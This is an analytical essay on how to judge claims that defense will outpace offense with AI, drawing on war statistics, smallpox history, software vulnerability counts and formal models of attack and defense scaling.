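# What evidence should be required before believing defense will outpace offense

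## What it means to say that defense will outpace offense

Many arguments about dangerous technologies depend on whether protection will improve faster than attack. Debates about artificial intelligence (AI) often include a short exchange in which one person warns that AI will soon help someone make a bioweapon, and another answers that AI will also make the vaccine. In computer security, the fear is that AI will find software flaws for hackers, and the reply is that it will find them for the programmers who fix them. The same argument arises about AI itself, when optimists expect well-behaved systems to stop badly behaved ones.

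Both speakers in the vaccine exchange may be right, since AI could make a pathogen cheaper to build and a vaccine quicker to design. To tell whether offense or defense has the advantage, one has to compare the two, and scholars of war call this comparison the offense-defense balance.

### The balance as a ratio of costs

The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend to reach a given goal, compared with how much the defender must spend to prevent it. Defense has the advantage when stopping an attack costs less than mounting it.

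Suppose a criminal group wants a hospital's patient records. Stealing them would cost the group $100,000 in tools and skilled labor, and the hospital could prevent the theft for $50,000. Defense has the advantage, by two to one. Now let the same group aim only to knock the hospital's booking system offline for an afternoon. That might cost $2,000 to do and $60,000 to prevent, which is an offense advantage of thirty to one, with the same attacker and the same hospital. A foreign intelligence agency that already owns the tools would change the figures again. A ratio therefore belongs to a particular attacker, target and goal, and a sentence such as "cyber favors the defender" has no definite meaning until someone supplies all three. (Whether anyone can measure such ratios well in practice is a separate dispute.)

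A favorable ratio also does not make the defender safe. If the hospital has only $30,000 to spend on security, it loses its records even though defense has the advantage.

The idea comes from the study of war between states. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave it its modern form in a 1978 article on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbors less safe. He asked whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack. If it can spend less, states can protect themselves without much alarming each other, and arms races tend to die down. Jervis separated this from the question of whether a state does better to strike first or wait, given the forces it already has. In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the cost version more precisely, as the ratio between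 the forces an attacker needs to take territory and the forces the defender needs to hold it. They assumed that both sides use their forces about as well as possible, which is a strong assumption to apply to hospitals or public health agencies.

Jervis had in mind a handful of states that could all afford armies. The people who might attack with a pathogen or a computer virus are a much larger and more varied group, and for them the absolute price of an attack matters as well as its price relative to defense. Suppose an engineered outbreak costs $10 million to cause and $1 billion to prevent, and AI then makes both ten times cheaper. The ratio stays at one to a hundred, so the balance has not changed, but a group with $2 million can now afford an attack that it couldn't before.

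### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that defense will outpace offense may mean any of these:

- Defense has the advantage now.
- The balance is moving toward defense, whichever side it favors today.
- Defense will win in the long run, once both sides have learned to use the new technology fully.
- No catastrophe will happen on the way there.

The claim that defense will outpace offense can mean that defense has the advantage today, that the balance is moving toward defense, that defense will win in the long run, or that no catastrophe will occur. People confuse these claims without noticing, partly because the first three sound like reasons to believe the fourth, but each needs different evidence. Showing an advantage today requires comparing the current costs of attack and defense, and showing movement requires comparing them at two dates. Showing a long-run victory requires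 a theory of where the contest settles. Whether catastrophe is avoided depends on the worst event before the contest settles, and so on how many attackers there are, how much harm each could do, and how long that period lasts. If each year of a transition carries a 2% chance of disaster, the total chance is about 10% over five years and about 33% over twenty, even if both transitions end in the same secure world.

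Defense had the advantage in the First World War, and the war was still a catastrophe. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, note that most analysts before 1914 failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance toward defense. The states involved did not expect the years of trench warfare that followed. Experts can therefore get even the claim about the present wrong, though it looks like the easiest of the four to check.

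A shift toward defense does not necessarily make the world safer either. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) argues that states fare worst when offense has an intermediate advantage. When offense is overwhelmingly strong, wars are likely, but they tend to be small, quick and comparatively cheap. In the intermediate range, states must pay for heavy armament to deter attack, and the wars that do break out are larger, longer and more destructive. If that is right, a world that moves from an extreme offense advantage toward defense gets worse before it gets better. Trager draws his cases from wars between organized powers, from the Warring States periods of China and Japan to the World Wars, and his reasoning relies on deterrence, so it may not apply to a lone attacker whom nobody can deter.

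Smallpox shows that defense can win in the long run without preventing a catastrophe along the way. The first vaccine dates from 1796, but the World Health Organization (WHO) did not declare the disease eradicated until May 8, 1980, according to the history magazine Origins. By then smallpox had killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century alone, a figure Our World in Data takes from Donald Henderson, the physician who directed the WHO's eradication program. A prediction in 1800 that vaccination would defeat smallpox would have been right, but it would not have meant that people were safe in the meantime. Smallpox was also easier to defeat in one respect, because nobody was paying to redesign the virus each time vaccination made progress.

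In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that was strikingly good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The company first gave it to a limited group of businesses and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing, so that they could begin repairs before others had similar models. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expect such models to help defenders more than attackers once the field reaches a new equilibrium. But they warn that the transition "may be tumultuous regardless" and that attackers could hold the advantage in the short term. They cite the fuzzer as a precedent, a program that bombards software with random input until something crashes. Some people feared that fuzzers would help attackers find new flaws. Fuzzers did, but they later became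 a standard tool of defense. The team works for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the prediction that defenders will benefit more.

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), a forum post, argues that AI will raise the risk of extinction from biology whether the balance favors offense or defense. It claims that nobody today knows enough to build a pathogen that would kill everyone. AI that speeds up biology in general would bring that knowledge closer, even if every AI model refused to help with weapons, so the ability would go from zero to something above zero. The post suggests that a very powerful AI might later remove the danger, but only by taking control of the world.

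Readers of the post attacked both premises. One doubted that present ability is anywhere near zero. Another pointed out that the argument assumes AI will speed up biological research but not the management of that research. The second objection is serious, because if monitoring and regulation speed up equally, the dangerous period may be no worse than it would have been without AI. But the optimist still has to show that they will keep up during those years, and a forecast about the final state doesn't show that.

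### Invented and deployed defenses

The 300 million deaths from smallpox came after the vaccine existed. Lecture slides from the University of Pittsburgh cite a WHO estimate that 15 million people caught the disease and two million died of it in 1967, 171 years after the vaccine was invented. Those people's protection depended on whether a dose had reached their town.

A defense is invented when someone has shown that it works, and deployed when it is in place where an attack would land. A vaccine is deployed when the people exposed to the germ have received it, and a software patch when it is installed on the computers that run the faulty program. Someone who answers the bioweapon warning with "AI will make the vaccine" is talking only about invention. The vaccine must still be tested, manufactured, transported and accepted by the people who need it. All of these steps belong on the defender's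 side of the cost ratio. Leaving them out makes defense look cheaper and faster than it is, and an attacker can strike before they are finished.

Software is a current example. One reader who replied to *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argued that Mythos had already vindicated the optimists, because defenders with even a small lead time (a period in which they have a capability that attackers lack) could patch every security problem the model can find. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, the freely available code on which much of the internet depends. By November 2, 2026, the models had found 37,966 candidate flaws over the previous year. The company and its contractors had reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers, who had released fixes for 629. A fix protects only the machines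 that install it, and Anthropic notes that the fixes it counts may not be widely installed.

These figures can support either optimism or pessimism, depending on which one a person picks. In May, the open-source security project Openwall (2026) relayed the count at that time, which was 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed. In a little over five months, the fixed share of reported flaws doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix tripled from 1,499 to 4,458.

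The backlog figures show where the delay is. Anthropic reported in May that finding flaws had become much easier, and that the bottleneck was the human capacity to check and report them and to design and deploy fixes. When AI makes flaws easier to find, it adds to the stock of invented defenses straight away, but deployment moves only as fast as the slowest step. The figures don't measure how many flaws criminals can exploit, because many of the reports are recent, some may be false alarms, and an attacker must discover a flaw before using it. They also leave out the repairs that companies make to their own products.

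A partly deployed defense can even help attackers for a while. Once a fix is public, an attacker can study it to find the flaw and then attack machines that have not installed it. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can write working attacks on flaws that are known but not yet widely patched.

### Three kinds of argument

People who believe that defense will outpace offense support the belief in different ways.

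In a trend argument, someone predicts the future balance between offense and defense from the past record without explaining what produced that record. For instance, the cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold with no noticeable rise in biological attacks, and some optimists conclude that further progress in biology won't lead to a rise.

A general-model argument works from abstract features of a contest, such as what happens as both sides grow, without describing any particular attack or defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe offer one about the search for software flaws. When attackers and defenders can both find more flaws, attackers gain at first because they find some that defenders have missed. If this ability keeps growing, defenders eventually find every flaw there is to find, leaving nothing to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe work out the same pattern for ground invasions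 in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, and they expect it wherever a defender has many vulnerable points to cover.

A mechanism-level case describes an attack, a defense, the steps by which the defense stops the attack, and the evidence for each step. For example, a criminal may want to break into computers through a flaw in the Firefox web browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can search its code with an AI model, repair the flaws the model finds, and send the repaired version to users before the criminal discovers the same flaw. The evidence for the search and repair is that Mozilla patched 271 Firefox flaws it had identified with help from Mythos, according to Open Source For You's *IBM Joins Project Glasswing Amid 10,000+ Flaw Discovery*. The case would also need evidence of how quickly users receive the new version and how many usable flaws the search missed.

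## The case from history: past technologies did not upset the balance

In December 2023 the writer Maxwell Tabarrok published an essay making the trend argument for AI. He argued that other technologies have changed as radically, yet history holds little evidence of large shifts in the balance between offense and defense. The essay opens with the exchange about bioweapons and vaccines and notes that most predictions of this kind rest on intuition, such as the sense that AI agents hunting for software flaws or autonomous drones attacking military targets would greatly shift the balance. Tabarrok supported his argument with three historical records.

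The cost of computing has fallen ten-millionfold since the 1970s. Tabarrok asked what people in the 1970s would have predicted if told that by 2020 a terrorist could carry more computing power in his pocket than IBM had ever produced. They would probably have expected chaos. Yet no country has gained a decisive advantage in hacking. Computers still catch viruses and ransomware, but attacks do not endanger a large part of the internet's economic value. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, which Tabarrok considered in line with growth in the economy and in the share of it that is online.

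His record for war is a chart of war deaths per head of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate jumps from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they fought with tanks and airstrikes. No invention in between pushed the rate far outside its range from 1400 to 1650. His third record is from biology, where sequencing a genome became a million times cheaper and attacks did not noticeably increase.

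Tabarrok allowed that a threshold might lie ahead, or that AI might be unlike everything before it, but he concluded that, given this stability, such a claim needs a lot of evidence. He expected AI to change the world roughly as the industrial revolution did, without giving small groups the power to destroy countries. His standard of proof would apply to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which warns that developing AI for defense may also speed up offense and shift the balance "in sometimes unpredictable ways".

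The argument works well against people who infer danger from low prices alone. Computing became ten million times cheaper and the internet did not collapse, so a steep fall in the price of a useful tool does not automatically mean that attackers win. How much more the argument shows depends on whether the three records measure the balance between offense and defense, and on how much danger an uneventful record can rule out.

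### Deaths and losses as indicators

Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher in AI law and policy, replied to Tabarrok in February 2024 that deaths in war do not measure the offense-defense balance. The chart combines deaths from every war, and no single offense-defense balance applies to all of them. Deaths also depend on how many soldiers a government can mobilize and how long it will go on fighting. The First World War is one of the highest peaks on the chart even though its defenses were strong. Strong defenses can raise the death rate by making wars longer.

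The war in Ukraine may be a current example. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counted 77,700 dead on the Russian side in 2025 and 14,000 on the Ukrainian side, according to NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026). This gap suggests that the invader lost many soldiers for each advance, yet no other war between states killed as many people that year. Massacres can also raise death totals as much as a new weapon can. *Conflict trends*, a yearly survey from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), reports that deaths from one-sided violence against civilians rose from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025 because of the conflict in Sudan.

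In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) proposed a more direct indicator of a period's overall balance, which is how its wars went. He judged it virtually impossible to work out the balance by inspecting the period's weapons, because many inventions arrive together and some favor offense while others favor defense. Under his test, defense had the advantage if wars were long contests of attrition in which little land changed hands, and offense had it if wars were short and decisive battles settled who controlled large territories. Fearon used this test to compare 1648–1789 with 1815–1913, drawing on an existing data set of wars that involved Europe's great powers.

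| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power, per year | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Wars between great powers, per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | under 10 months |
| Average great-power battle deaths in those wars | 152,070 | 38,620 |

Before Napoleon, armies spent much of their time besieging fortresses, and Frederick the Great complained that a prince could hope for no more than a small frontier city. After Napoleon, mass armies and better roads, and later railways, let a winner reach the enemy's capital. So the balance moved, and the median war became about a fifth as long. Observers at the time saw the Napoleonic Wars as a radical shift toward offense and the First World War as a radical shift back toward defense. Both shifts happened in the centuries Tabarrok's chart covers, but his flat long-run trend doesn't show them.

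Fearon's figures also fit poorly with the theory Jervis made famous. It predicts more war when offense is stronger, but war became rarer and, on average, less deadly. Fearon's explanation is that a strong offense makes war a bigger gamble. Suppose two rulers divide a region between them, and each cares more about keeping his last province than about adding another to a large realm. Fearon represents this by valuing a share *x* of the region at √*x*. If war is equally likely to end in total victory or total defeat, it is worth 0.5 to each ruler, the same as holding a quarter of the region for certain. Each would therefore accept any settlement that left him more than 25%.

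If a third outcome is possible, a stalemate in which each ruler keeps half, and all three are equally likely, war is worth about 0.57 and neither ruler will settle for less than 32%. The range of settlements that both prefer to fighting shrinks from 25–75% to 32–68%, so Fearon expects negotiations to fail more often. Rulers had good reason to fear an all-or-nothing war. He found no major-power monarch between 1648 and the French Revolution who lost his throne after a war, either to the enemy or to a revolt at home. But between 1815 and 1975, according to a study he cites, 44% of the governments that started a war and lost it fell violently within about three years.

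Other evidence in the same paper supports the older theory. Distance favors the defender, and 59 of 67 wars between states since 1815 involved neighbors or countries separated by less than 150 miles of water. The great powers have also avoided fighting each other since the invention of nuclear weapons, which make conquest close to impossible. Fearon's comparison is weak in places because the later period has only four wars between great powers, and his indicator responds to anything that makes wars decisive, even if it helps attackers and defenders equally. Still, if leaders fight less when offense grows stronger, the death rate can stay level or fall while the balance moves toward offense.

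Online losses are weak evidence for a similar reason. Several of Tabarrok's readers pointed out that people don't put valuable things where they expect to lose them. If computer defenses had been much worse, banks and shops would have stayed off the internet. The internet would be smaller, but an observer might find the same fraction of it under attack and conclude that the balance had been stable. That fraction could also fail to show how far strong encryption, which anyone can now download and no government is known to break, has shifted part of the contest toward defenders.

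The military budget that Tabarrok cites is closer to a measure of the balance, since it is at least a cost. Growth of 4% a year for forty years multiplies a budget by almost five. Defenders who spend that much more to keep their losses level may be facing stronger attackers, or they may be protecting more property, as Tabarrok supposes. Nobody can tell which without knowing what the attackers spent.

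### How much a quiet record can exclude

The biological record is short. One reader observed that small groups had been able to afford sequencing for only about eight years when Tabarrok wrote. Before that, a fall in price from a thousand times what they could afford to a hundred times made no practical difference to them. Sequencing also only reads DNA, while an attacker has to make something and spread it.

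Eight years without a major attack are compatible with a high yearly chance of one. If the chance of an attack is the same every year, *p*, the chance of eight years without one is (1 − *p*)⁸, which is about 5% when *p* is 31%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the yearly chance could therefore be as high as about 31%. Three more years without an attack would lower that limit only to about 24%.

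The true chance is almost certainly far below 31%, but the evidence for this comes from other sources, such as what investigators know about how few groups have tried and why they failed. As a rule of thumb, *n* years without an event exclude only yearly chances above about 3/*n*. Excluding a 1% yearly chance from the record alone therefore takes about 300 years without an event, yet a 1% yearly chance gives a 63% chance of at least one event within a century. This calculation assumes that *p* stays the same. If AI raises *p*, the years before AI give no upper limit for the years after.

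A record of avoiding extinction is also flawed evidence, because nobody is left to observe the cases that went wrong. If half of a thousand civilizations like ours destroyed themselves, historians in the other 500 would look back on an unbroken record of survival, and so would historians in the last ten if 990 did. They can therefore infer little from their own survival about how often civilizations destroy themselves. This survivorship bias affects any argument of the form "new weapons have never wiped us out, so they won't."

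Survivorship distorts the record only for disasters that leave nobody able to write history. A war or plague that kills a tenth of humanity leaves plenty of witnesses. The problem also occurs locally. O'Keefe notes that history is full of societies that stronger neighbors conquered or eradicated, for whom a temporary disadvantage was enough. In Fearon's terms, many of these defeats would count as differences in power between two sides, which are separate from the offense-defense balance. The distinction matters for testing the theory, but the losers suffered the same harm either way, and a worldwide average of deaths per head largely conceals it.

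### The largest wars

Disasters short of extinction leave records, and the frequency of smaller ones might help in judging the risk of the largest. Tabarrok's chart is hard to use for this because it has a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up multiplies the death rate by ten. One reader put the range of the line at roughly 1 to 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year. In a world of eight billion people, that is 80,000 to eight million deaths a year. The UCDP's total for 2025, which NPR gives as about 244,600 deaths from organized violence, is about 3 per 100,000. A year thirty times worse would still fit inside the range that Tabarrok calls stable. He is right that the range has lasted for centuries, but people who worry about catastrophe are worried about its upper end.

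O'Keefe argued that the upper end of conflict death rates has been rising. On his reading of the chart, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, but several in each later century did. No war matched the Thirty Years' War for about 300 years, and then two did in the twentieth century. One reader suggested that a war in the 1600s could be just as deadly for the country that fought it (he put the toll of the English Civil War at 4.5% of the population), but that the peaks were lower because such wars were scattered, whereas in 1914 much of the world fought at the same time. Another reader objected that a few extreme wars are too little data to establish any trend. O'Keefe replied that this objection had moved him significantly away from his point about rising peaks.

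The second objection comes from a long dispute among statisticians. In his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that many kinds of violence have declined, including war between great powers, whose peace since 1945 the historian John Gaddis called the "Long Peace." Tabarrok needs only a flat trend, which is a weaker claim than Pinker's. Both claims depend on how long a quiet period must last before it counts as evidence.

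War deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, enormous wars account for most of the total. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) gives a formula for the sizes of the largest of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Under that formula, wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. A few decades without a huge war can therefore be ordinary luck, and it takes a longer record to tell whether the risk has changed. An average taken from past wars will also tend to be too low, since most of the worst possible wars haven't happened yet.

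Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined 565 conflicts of the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. They estimated that the true average toll is at least one and a half times the average in the data. In the more reliable records of the last 500 years, they found no trend in how often large wars occur. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb says that claiming a decline requires waiting three times the average gap between events. For wars like the two world wars, with a yearly chance of 1%, that means 300 years. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who studied wars between states, says the postwar peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the sizes and dates of wars could prove that anything had changed, though data on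 who fought and why might shorten the wait.

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker replied to Taleb that the Long Peace is a fact about the past, not a forecast. He thought luck alone was an unlikely explanation, because conquest of territory had also almost vanished, conscription had shrunk, and developed countries had stopped planning for war with each other. But he conceded that war may have become less likely while the worst imaginable war has become more damaging.

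Later studies have mostly supported his view. They look for the date when the whole pattern of war deaths changed, so they can draw on many more wars than the few largest. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of an exceptionally violent period. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) also identified 1950 as the most likely turning point.

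Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel then showed in *After the Hemoclysm* that most earlier researchers had used a skewed dataset. It counted a nineteenth-century war only if Britain or France recognized both sides as states, so it contained no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. This made the nineteenth century look too peaceful. With a fuller list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, they found that wars began far less often after 1950.

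Their list ends in 2011, and the number of conflicts has risen since then. PRIO counts 65 active conflicts in 2025, the most since 1946, and the number of conflicts between states doubled in a year from four to eight. Only 13 of the 65 passed 1,000 battle deaths, so most are too small to provide much evidence about great wars.

Conventional war probably did become less frequent after 1950, though the size of the next very large war remains unknown. Spagat and colleagues favor a political explanation. American and Soviet leaders learned from the Korean War how dangerous it was to try to overturn the status quo by force, and they kept later wars limited while building ever larger nuclear arsenals. If they are right, deaths fell during the same decades in which the capacity to kill grew fastest, and anyone judging the danger of weapons by the death rate would have reached the wrong conclusion.

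### What a better trend argument would need

Tabarrok's records do put a burden of proof on people whose only argument is that AI is powerful. But to support a forecast that defense will keep up, a trend argument needs an indicator that shifts with the balance between offense and defense. For war, that could be Fearon's measure, the length and decisiveness of the fighting. For software, it could be the price of stealing a mid-sized hospital's patient records in 2016 and in 2026, alongside what the hospital paid for protection in each year. These figures are harder to collect than deaths or losses, but if they stayed flat, they would show what Tabarrok wants his records to show, that the balance had not shifted.

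The past cases must also resemble the future one in the ways that matter. Most of Tabarrok's evidence concerns states fighting for territory and criminals working for profit, with technologies that spread over decades, so it is weaker evidence about a single attacker with an engineered pathogen. Pessimists can choose convenient comparisons too. One of Tabarrok's critics proposed invasive species and new diseases as the right precedents for AI, since their arrival has often been fatal to the populations already there. Both comparisons need an explanation of why the cases are alike in how many people could attack, how much harm each could do, and how fast defenders could react.

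Finally, anyone arguing from history has to give some reason to expect the stability to last. Tabarrok suggested one, which he called underdeveloped. Every attacker is also a defender, since an invading army must hold the land it takes and hackers must secure their own machines. A technology that makes attack easier therefore also makes attackers more vulnerable. This suggestion is useful because one can check where it applies. It fits rival states well, but not a person who releases a pathogen, holds no territory and doesn't expect to survive. O'Keefe doubts that it fits an AI, which might not need to defend itself against the weapons it uses on people.

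Some of his readers preferred an economic explanation for the calm in cybersecurity. When attacks cost victims more, companies spend more on careful programming until the losses are bearable again. That process could well continue with AI, but only if the early attacks are small enough to survive and defenders have time to respond before the next one.

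## The case from general models: scaling, feedback and adaptation

An argument from a trend needs a reason to expect the trend to continue, and a general model can supply one. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe's models predict that growth on both sides will help attackers at first and defenders later. Working through the models shows which assumptions this prediction depends on.

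### Growth on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the balance between offense and defense can shift even when both sides grow at the same rate, as they might if hackers and programmers used the same AI to look for flaws. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones defined the balance as the ratio of spending that an attacker needs for victory. On this definition, if $3 million of attack just beats $1 million of defense, $6 million must just beat $2 million. But the ratio can change as the sums grow. A country that walls off half its border gains little protection, because the enemy will go through the other half. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as hard to overcome. France's Maginot Line may be a real case. France did not extend these fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. If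 both countries had spent twice as much, the French might have held.

Garfinkel and Dafoe model such effects with a contest success function, E[*S*] = F(*A*, *D*), which gives the attacker's expected success, E[*S*], for a given investment by the attacker, *A*, and by the defender, *D*. Success might mean soldiers who get past the front line, or software flaws that only the attacker knows about. One can then keep *A* and *D* equal, raise both, and see whether the attacker does better or worse.

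In their model of a ground invasion, the defender must guard a number of points along a front without knowing where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker masses its troops at a few points. It must outnumber the defenders at a point by some ratio to break through (a military rule of thumb is three to one), and only so many troops can fight at one point before they get in each other's way. Take ten points and a required ratio of two to one, the values behind the graphs in the paper, and suppose each point has room for 1,000 attackers. With 1,000 soldiers on each side, the defender has 100 at every point. The attacker sends all 1,000 to one of them, loses 200 in overcoming the 100 defenders, and gets 800 through. Larger armies give these results:

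| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

The attacker gains at first because it can overwhelm more points, but it loses that advantage once the defender has a strong force at every point. With 5,000 defenders, no army of any size can get through, because only 1,000 attackers fit at each point and they cannot beat the 500 defenders there.

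That last result depends on the limit on crowding. The model also assumes that all points are equally easy to defend and that no reinforcements arrive during a battle. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to their assumptions. A far more detailed model with several dozen parameters, by the military analyst Stephen Biddle and his colleagues, produces the same pattern.

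Their software model has the same structure. A program contains *N* flaws, and each side finds more of them the harder it looks. The attacker wants zero-days, which are flaws it can use before the software's maker has a fix. The number it can expect is

E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The number of zero-days the attacker can expect is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share that the defender has missed. In a program with ten flaws, if each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. If each finds nine, the figure falls back to 0.9, and when both find all ten it is zero.

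Garfinkel and Dafoe trace the pattern to four conditions. A defender who fully covers a weak point must be almost sure to hold it. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. At lower levels of investment, the attacker must be able to find gaps. And the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point.

A warship defending itself against missiles probably can't meet the condition about covering every point, because interceptors packed densely enough to form a solid wall around it would interfere with one another. Suppose each interceptor has a 70% chance of destroying its target and the ship fires two at every incoming missile. About 9% of the missiles get through, which is roughly one in an attack of ten and nine in an attack of 100, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors at the larger attack. Growth on both sides therefore keeps helping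 the attacker. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover and take on several attackers in turn, though Garfinkel and Dafoe call that plausible but far from certain.

### A program with twenty flaws

A simplified version of the flaw model shows how good defenders must become before growth on both sides starts to protect them. The numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real program. Suppose each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other side. The attacker then finds a particular flaw that the defender misses with probability *p*(1 − *p*). Its chance of ending up with at least one such flaw is

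1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))ᴺ

For a program with 20 flaws, this gives:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a flaw the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 62% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

A defender who goes from finding an average of 5% of flaws to finding 95% is no safer if the attacker has improved as much. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the last few percent of improvement.

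Larger programs are harder to protect. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 99.9% of them, there is still a 63% chance that the attacker has one the defender missed. For that chance to fall to 2%, each side would have to find about 99.998%. The model is therefore of little use without estimates of how many flaws a program has and what share of them defenders have found.

The risk falls if both sides tend to find the same flaws. An attacker who finds exactly what the defender finds has no zero-days, however skilled it is. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may overlap more than human experts do, which would favor defenders even in the early stages. But the overlap has to be almost complete. If the two searches always have the same result for 18 of the 20 flaws and are independent on the other two, an attacker who finds half of all flaws still has a 44% chance of finding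 at least one that the defender missed.

The overlap between what attackers and defenders find can matter more than which side has the better AI. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, imagines a superior AI defender that deals with a million weaknesses and attack techniques while an inferior attacker finds only a thousand. If the better AI finds everything the weaker one does, the defender has dealt with all of the attacker's thousand. If both draw at random from a larger pool, the attacker needs only one item outside the defender's million. Even if that million made up 99% of the pool, the defender would have missed about ten of the attacker's thousand.

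The attacker and defender can also have unequal budgets. If the attacker finds each flaw with probability *a* and the defender with probability *d*, the term *p*(1 − *p*) becomes *a*(1 − *d*). The model's most encouraging result is that a defender who finds 99% of the flaws keeps the risk at about 18% or less, however large the attacker's budget, because even a perfect attacker can use only the flaws that remain. But the risk rises with the number of attackers. If the defender finds 95% of the flaws, one attacker who finds 5% has about a 5% chance of holding a flaw the defender missed. A hundred such attackers, searching independently, find more than 99% of the flaws between them, and the chance that at least one of them holds a missed flaw is 64%.

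### When new flaws keep arriving

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear during the contest. In practice, programmers keep adding them, and each new flaw starts a race to find it. If attackers and defenders find flaws at equal speed, attackers win half of these races. If both speeds double, defenders close each flaw sooner, but attackers still win half the races, so defenders never run out of flaws to find.

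So whether faster searching makes people safer depends on how many new flaws appear. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws as a queue that grows as programmers introduce them and shrinks as they are patched or successfully attacked. In the model, when AI speeds up both attack and defense fourfold, successful attacks rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If only the attackers speed up, the rate rises to 13.23.

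The fourfold rise follows from assuming that AI also makes flaws arrive four times as fast. Attackers still exploit the same share of them. If flaws kept arriving at the original rate of five per unit of time, the faster defenders could patch ten in that time. The backlog would almost disappear, and the same equations would give fewer than about 0.1 successful attacks per unit of time. So the model can support alarm or reassurance, depending on whether AI increases the supply of flawed code as fast as it improves the search for flaws.

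Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, add attackers who draw in other attackers, as happens when word of a flaw spreads. In their model, the average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the crowd of attackers grows at a rate below both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare capacity to patch. In their starting example, the crowd grows at a rate of 0.15, defenders discover flaws at 0.25, and their spare patching capacity is 0.20, so each flaw suffers 34 attacks on average. When they double the powers of both sides, the crowd's growth rate rises to 0.55 but the discovery rate rises only to 0.50, and the average becomes infinite. Most flaws still suffer a limited number of attacks, but a few stay undiscovered for so long that they dominate the average. Yun and colleagues found that long delays were common in records of more than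 4,000 flaws in open-source software.

This result is also sensitive to the model's assumptions. Attackers leave once they have used a flaw, and the doubling applies to how fast they recruit others but not to how fast they finish, so the crowd's growth rate nearly quadruples. If attackers also finished twice as fast, the growth rate would be 0.30, and the formula would give about 6.6 attacks per flaw, compared with the original 34. Cosandal and colleagues consider a version in which attackers also gradually lose interest, and the average stays finite in that version.

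In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally. Defenders remove more flaws before release, but attackers find the remaining ones faster, and the two effects cancel. He drew on reliability testing theory, in which more testing of a large program makes the next flaw slower to find but never uses up the supply. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that flaws can run out, so defenders in their model can eventually win.

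### Adaptation and the lesson of peak oil

The models so far take each side's investment as given. But as some of Tabarrok's readers noted about cybersecurity, defenders spend more when attacks cost them more. A broader version of this argument is an analogy between worries about new weapons and the fear, at its height in the early 2000s, that oil production would peak and civilization would collapse. Oil prices reached a record in 2008, but civilization did not collapse. The forecasters had projected the rising price without asking how buyers would respond. If oil goes from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics manufacturer that can use $150 worth of vegetable oil instead will switch. Its costs rise by $50, and the new oil price is only an upper limit on what it pays.

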